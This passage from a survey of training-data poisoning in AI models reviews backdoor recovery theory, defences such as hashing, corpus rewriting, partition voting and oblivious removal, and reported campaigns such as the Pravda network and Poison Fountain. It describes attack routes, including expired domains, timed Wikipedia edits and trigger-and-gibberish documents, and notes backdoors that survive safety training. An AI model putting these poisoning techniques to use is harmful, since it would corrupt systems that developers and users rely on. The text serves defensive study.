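He then withheld the correct labels, so the defender used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method from the TrojAI tests, to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed to reach the target even with 10,000 examples. The defender's training was the same throughout, so the added difficulty came from obtaining good examples.

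### What the defender needs to have already

Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access alone doesn't provide representative triggers. They might come from testers who try to provoke the model or from investigations after an incident. Under the theorem, a defender who already holds about 250 labelled examples is guaranteed a copy of the rule for a backdoor planted with 250 documents. A developer who has found nothing suspicious has no triggers, and one who has seen a single incident has one. One trigger could well be enough if the rule is a fixed phrase like SUDO, but almost certainly not if it concerns writing style.

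The reconstructed copy is also of limited use, because it can tell the defender whether a given input is a trigger but doesn't describe the rule in words. Someone who knows the planted response could get nearly the same information by running the suspect model, as Kaneko did to label examples in the PICCOLO experiment. A defender who can check triggers also may not be able to produce them. With the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, anyone who reads the public key in the weights can check a trigger, but only the attacker can make one. Kaneko's theorem doesn't settle whether poisoned data could plant a rule with that property.

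The theorem applies only to recovering the rule, not to detecting or removing a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

Kaneko's definitions cover only attacks in which the training examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor later works and the attacker can't optimise those examples against a secret key. The models of Bouaziz and colleagues learned responses to prompts that never appeared in their training corpus, so they may fall outside the theorem. The prose poison of Hu and colleagues doesn't fit the definitions directly either, because it contains no labelled examples. However, a defender who recognises one of those documents as poison can read the rule in it.

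The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The central proof is only a few lines long and follows almost directly from the definitions, which makes a hidden mistake less likely. The experiments are weaker evidence because they test only fine-tuning and use lists of 16 numbers, which are much too short for real cryptographic security. They show that fine-tuning fails to learn the hard rule, but a cleverer algorithm might learn it at that size.

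### Controlling documents and controlling training

Kaneko sorts earlier results by the way in which the trigger rule gets into the model. The same distinction separates someone who plants web pages from someone who runs the training:

| Result | What the attacker controls | What the proof says about the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | the finished model | can't detect the backdoor by testing, or make it fire even with the weights |
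| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | the random numbers used in training | can't detect the backdoor even with the weights and the data |
| Draguns and colleagues | the weights | can't make the backdoor fire even with the weights |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | the whole function | can't recognise the trigger even when it arrives |
| Kaneko | the labels of poisoned examples | can learn the trigger rule from enough representative examples |

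In the first four rows, the attacker is a dishonest training company, an insider or the publisher of an open-weight model. Someone who downloads a model from such a publisher can't rule out a backdoor by testing it, however thoroughly. None of these attackers needs to get a document past a crawler or a filter, so the poison count and the inclusion probability don't affect their costs.

An attacker who only places documents on the web doesn't choose the developer's random numbers or write anything into the weights. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor depends on the attacker influencing the model in some such way, other than through labels, and no known poisoning attack has gained cryptographic protection this way.

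Poison on the web may still be hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable, but they base this on the success of spectral signatures, which would probably miss 250 poisoned documents in a web corpus. Kaneko's theorem doesn't help either, because it puts no limit on the work needed to find the first triggers. A developer with 250 unknown poisoned documents among 260 million has to find those triggers before the theorem applies.

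## Defences that do not require finding the poison

A developer does not need to find poisoned documents if it can keep them from affecting the model's behaviour. It can accept only data that nobody has changed since a trusted person collected it, or process and train on the corpus in ways that limit the influence of a few hundred documents. If the model has already learned from the poison, some methods may remove the effect without locating the backdoor.

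### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its images gains nothing if developers check each image against a published cryptographic hash, because changing even one pixel changes the hash.

The six datasets that gained hashes after Carlini and colleagues' warning were CC3M, CC12M and four from the LAION family. The two that already had them were older face datasets, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked the hashes. The makers of COYO-700M, one of the two datasets in the $60 estimate, had not added hashes when the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues also added hash checking to the download tool behind 75% of the requests they recorded, but developers have to turn it on.

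Calculating hashes takes very little computation, but requiring an exact match discards many harmless images, because website owners often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of CC3M with a new one from 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A developer who required exact matches would have lost two thirds of the dataset. A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image changes little, would keep most of the harmlessly altered images. But an attacker could design a poisoned image to have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original.

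Carlini and colleagues also proposed two remedies for malicious edits timed to get into Wikipedia's dumps. One is for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article will be copied. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit would be online for about a tenth of the day, and roughly 90% would miss the dump. This assumes that the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from other accounts.

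Wikipedia could also hold each dump for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so the delay would reduce the share that remains from about half to about a tenth. About a tenth of malicious edits would also get through with the other remedy. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 6.5% Carlini and colleagues estimated for the attack itself, which is a deliberately low bound that counts every doubtful case as a failure for the attacker. The delay would help least on rarely visited articles and in languages with few moderators. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about both remedies but don't report that it adopted either.

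In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, guidance that recommends hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from. These measures protect data from tampering on its way to the developer. They do not protect against a page that was malicious from the start, because a hash only shows whether the page has changed since it was hashed.

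Hashes can't protect Common Crawl from an attacker who publishes new pages, because there is no earlier, trusted copy to compare them with. No moderator reviews the pages either. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust an image's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose everything that only one site has published, which is probably most of the web.

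Records of where text came from may be more useful for blocking a particular route. Graf and colleagues suggest removing all comments from web pages before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or comparing successive crawls and treating newly added comments as a higher risk, but they didn't test any of these. Removing comments would close that route if the software recognised every comment section, but the developer would also lose genuine discussions, and an attacker could still publish whole pages.

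### Rewriting every document

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, because this improves the quality of the corpus. Graf and colleagues tested whether it also removes poison. They inserted four kinds of planted text into pages that had passed the quality filters, split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. These are the shares of pages on which the planted text survived:

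| Planted text | Pages tested | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful request with a trigger, and an answer to it | 300 | trigger 6.7%, answer 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting nearly eliminated the gibberish, which suggests that it would work well against the SUDO pages. An attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents in the corpus for 250 to survive rewriting at a rate of 1.2%, though this estimate is rough because only three pages in the test survived. The results for harmful requests are also fairly good for the defender. Most of the harmful answers remained, but seldom with the trigger, so a model would have had few chances to connect the two.

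Planted claims survived about two thirds of the time, which is expected because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. An attacker who wanted 250 such claims in the final corpus would need to plant only about 380. Rewriting may also fail to remove the prose poison used by Hu and colleagues, which stated the trigger rule for their agentic backdoor as an ordinary fact. That attack would work only if the rewriting model preserved the command and web address accurately, and Graf and colleagues didn't test poison of this kind.

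Rewriting takes about twice as much computation as screening with a model of the same size, because the model writes roughly as many tokens as it reads. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters would add about 5% to the computation for training the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, and one with 8 billion would add about 41%. The added time would probably be proportionally greater, since language models write one token at a time. A developer that already rewrites its corpus for quality gets the protection without extra computation, but only if it doesn't also train on the original pages.

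### Training many models and letting them vote

A different kind of defence accepts that some poison will reach training and limits what each poisoned example can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed one for classifiers:

1. Divide the training examples into separate groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, they used the sum of the pixel values.
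2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Show each new input to all the models and take the most common answer.

Each example goes into only one group, so a poisoned example can change at most one vote. Suppose that 50 models look at a photograph, and 34 vote for "cat", 13 for "dog" and 3 for other animals. At worst, each poisoned image turns one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead of 21 by two. After ten poisoned images, "cat" still wins by 24 votes to 23. With eleven, "dog" could win by 24 to 23. Apart from a small correction for ties, the general rule is

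guaranteed number of poisoned examples = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2, rounded down

Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes one example from a group and may add a new one to another group.

The guarantee holds however subtle the poison is, and the defender can calculate it for each input from the votes alone. It also covers backdoors, because the models vote on an input with a trigger as they do on any other. The defender only has to assume that the trigger would not cause models trained on clean data to misclassify the input.

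The main cost is accuracy, since each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images at which the vote was still both correct and guaranteed for half of the test images:

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
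|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to learn that a vote among models trained on 20 examples each is still quite accurate. For photographs and traffic signs, adding models weakened the guarantee because each model became less accurate, which reduced the winning answer's lead. When Levine and Feizi let every model learn from all the photographs but only its own group's labels, accuracy with 50 models rose to 90.9%. However, this version protects only against false labels, and web pages have no separate labels.

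### The lethal dose

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how much poison any defence could tolerate. Let *n* be the number of clean examples that the most efficient learning method needs to get a particular answer right, and *N* the size of the training set. They conjecture that

tolerable poison ≈ *N*/*n*

up to a constant factor. Once there are about *N*/*n* poisoned examples, a random selection of *n* examples will contain one on average, so even the smallest useful sample is no longer reliable. For example, if a task takes 10,000 clean examples to learn, a dataset of one million can tolerate poison on the order of 100 examples, and a dataset of ten million can tolerate about 1,000.

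Wang and colleagues prove this limit for three simplified problems. In the easiest, all the inputs in a class look alike and the model only has to learn each class's name. In the second, the classes form overlapping clouds of points. In the hardest, the inputs have nothing in common and the model has to memorise every answer. The limit remains a conjecture for real images and text.

If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence. A defender can divide *N* examples into *N*/*n* groups, each just large enough to train a useful model. An attacker then has to poison a number of examples equal to a fixed fraction of *N*/*n* to change the result. Learning methods that need less data should make the defence stronger. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by also training each model on altered copies of its images. The guarantee roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled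 on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes another improvement, which uses each example to help train several models.

The limit may be too pessimistic when an attacker wants to cause errors on many unrelated inputs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that each input may need its own set of poisoned examples, so a single set may not affect them all. This objection seems weaker for a backdoor, because the same poison teaches the model to respond to the trigger wherever it appears.

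### How this fits with 250 documents at every size

Under the conjecture, the tolerable amount of poison grows in proportion to the corpus, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of documents was enough for an attack. The two are compatible because they concern different ways of training. Souly and colleagues trained one model on the whole corpus, so every poisoned document acted on the same weights. With voting, a larger corpus is split into more groups of the same size, each used to train its own model, so an attacker has to corrupt more models to change the result. The attacker would again need a fixed share of the corpus, as researchers used to assume, and a larger corpus would help the defender.

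Wang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Ji Gao and colleagues, who found that a defence is possible whenever the amount of poison grows more slowly than the training set. A constant 250 documents in a growing corpus would meet that condition. But the result is about classification, and a defence that is possible in principle may still be unaffordable.

Even for image classifiers, voting can be slow to run. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested it on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. They made each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 of these smaller networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, but classifying 50,000 test pictures took about two minutes instead of 15 seconds.

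To guarantee a language model's answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need about 1,250 models, trained on separate parts of the corpus and voting on the answer, if the winning answer usually led by 40 percentage points. Dividing the 260-billion-token corpus of Souly and colleagues among them would leave each with 208 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 10 million parameters. Training all 1,250 would take less than a thousandth of the computation needed for the original 13-billion-parameter model, but models that small can barely write coherent text, and voting wouldn't fix that.

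Alternatively, the developer could train 1,250 models with 13 billion parameters each. That would take 325 trillion tokens, about 24 times the number of distinct tokens in Beam's corpus. Training and each answer would also take 1,250 times as much computation as with one model of that size.

Voting also doesn't suit free text. Two unpoisoned models rarely write the same paragraph, so the models would have to vote on each token in turn. Often several next tokens are equally good, so the winner would have a small lead and the guarantee would be weak. A single wrong token can be enough to change a command. Voting is more plausible for models that choose from a short list, such as whether to allow or block a command. A developer could also fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model and have them vote, which would be much cheaper but would protect only against poison in the fine-tuning data.

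A few large models, each trained on a separate part of the corpus and voting on every answer, might still offer some protection without a formal guarantee. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned document can control a model completely, but in the experiments of Souly and colleagues even 100 never produced the backdoor. With five models, 250 poisoned documents would put only about 50 in each model's data. An attacker who wanted at least 250 in each would need about 1,250, or 750 if the attacker could direct them to three chosen models and win a majority of the votes. The attacker would therefore need three to five times as many documents, while the developer would have to run five models for every answer and accept that each had learned from a fifth of the data.

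### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who receives a finished model can't divide up its training data. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the defender may still be able to remove a backdoor, even one that nobody can detect. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

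Their method builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose that a program adds numbers between 0 and 99 and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but gives a wrong answer for 15% of possible questions. A user who wants 17 + 25 doesn't ask for it directly:

1. Pick a random number, such as 40.
2. Ask the program for 17 + 40, which is 57, and for 25 − 40, which is 85 because the count wraps around from 0 to 99.
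3. Ask the program for 57 + 85. The answer is 42, the same as 17 + 25.
4. Repeat with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

Each question looks random to the program, so the program has a 15% chance of answering it wrongly. At least one of the three answers is wrong in at most 45% of rounds, so the correct result comes up more than half the time, and a majority vote over enough rounds will find it. Someone who had deliberately made the program fail on 17 + 25 would gain little, because the user almost never asks that question.

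Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models. If the true answers nearly follow a linear formula or a polynomial, the defender can work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other, random-looking inputs, without access to the weights. For another class of problems, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model. This model may be wrong on some inputs, but it is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

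An older technique, randomised smoothing, also combines a model's answers to several inputs, but those inputs are all very similar to the suspicious one. An attacker can defeat it by planting the wrong answer for all such inputs. Sampling from the full range of ordinary inputs avoids this if the backdoor affects only a small part of that range.

The defence makes the strong assumption that a task's correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the idea could work for real systems. The method can't yet clean a language model, because nobody knows a formula for calculating the right reply to one request from the replies to random others.

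### Further training on clean data

Developers already train every language model further after pretraining, and this may remove a backdoor by overwriting what the model learned from the poison. But the backdoor may also survive, because clean text almost never contains the trigger. Training on such text therefore puts little pressure on the model to change how it responds to the trigger.

Extra pretraining on clean text takes fairly little compute. Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models for 1,700 steps on clean data, about 1.2% of Pythia's full training run, but this weakened the language-switching backdoor only gradually. They conclude that continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings. The developer also needs text that it knows to be clean, and if it could easily identify such text on a large scale, poisoning would be less of a problem in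 the first place.

The evidence on whether post-training removes the effects of poisoning is contradictory, and Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive. The gibberish backdoor of Yiming Zhang and colleagues and the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived post-training, but it removed most of the company preference that Graf and colleagues planted.

The effect of model size is just as unclear. That preference faded more in larger models, but Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor through safety training. They had not planted theirs in pretraining, however. These studies differ in the planted behaviour, the training stage at which it was planted and the kind of clean data, so they don't show which of these matters most.

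Developers may find it easier to control the order of training data. When Llama was fine-tuned, clean examples mostly erased the effect of the poison that came before them. A developer could therefore train on its least trusted web text first and its most carefully checked data last, as many already do to improve quality. It is unknown whether this would remove a backdoor from a full pretraining run.

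## Reported cases of poisoning outside the laboratory

Researchers who poison their own models know what they planted and can check its effect. Outside the laboratory, investigators have to establish separately that someone tried to plant poison, that it reached a training corpus, and that it changed a model. Many attempts have been reported, and a few studies have traced the material into a web archive or a released dataset. None of the cases below is a confirmed backdoor or comes with proof that poisoned training data changed a deployed model.

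### The Pravda network

The largest suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that the sites produce nothing original and copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to NewsGuard's audit, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

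In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project suggested that the network was writing for AI systems, and called this "LLM grooming". It inferred this mainly from how hard the sites were for people to use. One of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. But *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the group's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. Propagandists who had to meet a quota might publish just as many articles without considering AI.

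Leaked plans from a different Russian operation are better evidence of intent. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned reference websites for AI developers to scrape into their datasets. For Germany alone, it planned more than 200,000 web pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The plans don't show how much of this the agency carried out, or whether it worked. Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

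Some of the Pravda network's material has reached sources that developers use for training data. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia's source lists. It was published by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited Common Crawl and found content from the Pravda network and from Glassbridge, a pro-China network. DFRLab also reports "further signs of LLM ingestion", but an article's presence in Common Crawl doesn't show that it passed a developer's filters.

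If one in a thousand of the network's 2024 articles got into a corpus, the corpus would contain 3,600 of them, far more than the 250 documents used to plant the gibberish backdoor. But those 250 documents all paired the same phrase with the same response, while the network's articles cover many different stories. The company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted are a closer comparison, and instruction tuning removed most of the effect of those preferences.

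### Learning from poison or looking it up

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a false claim may come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved, without any change to the model.

A technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. They almost certainly found the page by searching, although Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents the case as training-data poisoning. A day is far too short for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release the result.

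In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers to questions about 15 false stories. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating the claims when they had described the claims as disinformation.

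They ran their own test in April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. These are the citations by type of question:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
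| Five on obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |
| Three on well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is a "data void", a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions.

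This explains the citations well, but it doesn't rule out an effect on training. A model that had learned from Pravda articles would probably also repeat them mostly on obscure topics, where its corpus would contain little else. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so. The claims in the other 17 could have come from training, other websites, or hallucination. The researchers also concede that a campaign could deliberately target data voids, though they think the Pravda network publishes too indiscriminately to be doing that.

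The more recent *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The share of answers citing such sources didn't rise before the election.

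The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 relevant answers. The rate in ordinary use must be much lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for these gaps in coverage.

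The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give people in the European Union at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. "At least" is too confident, since the calculation multiplies several rough figures and at one point treats the number of people who use chatbots for news as a number of monthly visits. The estimate also doesn't separate answers influenced by search results from answers influenced by training data.

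The cost of defence depends on whether a chatbot retrieves propaganda from the web or has learned it in training. A developer can block the addresses of known propaganda sites to stop a chatbot from retrieving them, and the Global Disinformation Index suggests a regularly updated list for this purpose, but blocking doesn't change what a model has already learned.

### Activists who want to spoil training data

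Activists are easier to study because they announce what they are doing. Poison Fountain, a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, launched publicly in January 2026. Website owners who support the project direct AI crawlers to it. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, reports that five people were involved at the start, some of them employees of large AI companies. Anthropic's report that a small number of documents can change a model encouraged them.

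Zhang and colleagues checked 322 samples of the service's output by hand and found errors in 68% of them. Common Crawl stored only 14 of the service's documents in the first half of 2026. Ten of the 14 were code, and all ten passed a rebuilt version of the filters used on the training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models. However, that training data comes from software repositories, not from Common Crawl.

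Even 250 such documents would probably not have the effect Poison Fountain's makers hope for, because the errors differ each time and a model has no single pattern to learn. A very large number of these documents might make a model slightly worse at programming, but Zhang and colleagues trained no models to test this.

In Common Crawl, they also found 4,353 documents generated by Iocaine, a program that traps crawlers in generated pages. These came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer and were nearly eight times as many as the documents from all the sites they had traced through Reddit. Filters would keep most of this text from reaching a model. In their tests, none of Iocaine's output passed FineWeb's filters and 3.8% passed C4's.

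The only page they found in FineWeb came from a maze run by the developer of Nepenthes, a similar program. The page's time stamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second, which confirmed its origin. The text was nonsense about baseball and the population of Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter gave it a 98.5% probability of being English. A single page like this would almost certainly have no measurable effect on a model.

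### Nightshade

Since January 2024, artists have been able to use Nightshade, a tool that makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns to draw the wrong thing for a particular prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, and that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in the first five days.

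The downloads show that many people were interested in poisoning image models, but not how many altered pictures people posted, how many reached a dataset, or whether any commercial model changed. Zhang and colleagues also cite later work in which such protective alterations became less effective once developers adapted their training or just enlarged the images first.

In the Reddit communities they studied, Zhang and colleagues found 31 posts, by supporters of AI or in mixed groups, about removing, bypassing or training on such alterations. Fourteen reported a removal tool, code for one, or a training test in which the alteration had failed. These are users' claims, but they suggest that people other than developers are also working against the tool that makes the alterations.

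### Checking old datasets for bought domains

Carlini and colleagues checked for unannounced attacks in which someone had bought expired domains to replace a dataset's images. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

They began with CC3M because they had its original images. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one that fitted the pattern. A speculator had bought it and was returning an advertisement in place of every image. They then compared files exactly and found two more candidates, but the owners of those domains had only let their registrations lapse temporarily and had re-encoded their images.

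LAION-400M was harder to check because its makers had kept only numerical summaries of the original images. By August 2022, about 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. Carlini and colleagues examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious.

The check would probably have caught someone who bought large domains to poison as many images as possible. It could easily have missed an attacker who poisoned only 1,000 chosen images spread over many small domains. Poisoning that many images was enough in the researchers' experiment. They examined a few thousand domains, about 0.1% of those with changed images, and the check does not cover purchases since 2022.

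### How people found these cases

| Case | Known effort | How people found it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | 3.6 million articles in 2024, cost unknown | Researchers tracked the sites and questioned chatbots | NewsGuard documented chatbots' reliance on the sites from August 2024, over two years after the earliest story in its audit |
| Poison Fountain | Five people at the start, 11 new versions from February to June 2026 | Its makers announced it, and Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for its address | Less than a year |
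| Page in FineWeb | One site with a ready-made program | Zhang and colleagues searched for the site's address | Over a year after the crawl |
| Nightshade | Unknown number of altered images | Its makers released it publicly | None |

The researchers already had a list of suspicious addresses, so the search took little effort. Nobody found any of this material by running a poison detector over a corpus. For Poison Fountain, the researchers had to use crawl records, because the service writes a new page for every visitor and a search for known text would find nothing. If an attacker used ordinary-looking sites and told nobody, those sites would not be on a list of suspicious addresses.

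### What the lack of confirmed cases can show

Perhaps few people have tried to poison training data. Zhang and colleagues examined 931,640 Reddit posts and identified 3,312 that described an action against AI. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning, not counting most posts about Nightshade, but people with criminal or military aims are unlikely to discuss them on Reddit. Attackers can also more easily publish a page for a chatbot to find by searching, which can work within a day, whereas an attack on training may take months and fail without the attacker knowing why. Repeating the domain check every year on newer datasets would give better evidence, as would searching archived crawls for rare phrases that appear on many unrelated sites and are always followed by the same kind of text.

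Filters may also be stopping most attempts. Outsiders would have trouble seeing this, because a developer that removes poison has little reason to announce it and may not want to reveal how its filters work. Researchers could test it by publishing harmless pages with unique markers and asking a developer to count how many reach the final corpus. If the markers got through about as often as the simulations predict, filters would not explain the lack of cases. Developers could also report how many pages from known propaganda sites they had before and after filtering.

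Some attacks may have succeeded without anyone noticing. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models. To test whether a model has learned a false story spread as propaganda, researchers could switch off web search and compare its answers with those of an earlier version whose training data ended before the story appeared. A difference would suggest that the model had learned the story. To show that the suspect pages were responsible, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one without those pages.

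For backdoors, the value of finding nothing depends on how good the search is. Suppose that researchers search *n* randomly chosen models with a method that catches a share *h* of all backdoors, and find none. With 95% confidence, the share of models with a backdoor is then at most about

3/(*nh*)

Microsoft's scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 test models backdoored to give a fixed reply, so *h* is about 0.88 for backdoors of that kind. If it found nothing in 100 deployed models, up to 3.4% of such models could still have one. If a method catches only 1% of some other kind of backdoor, the formula gives 300%, so the search provides no information about how common that kind is. Researchers would first have to measure *h* by planting backdoors of that kind in similar models.
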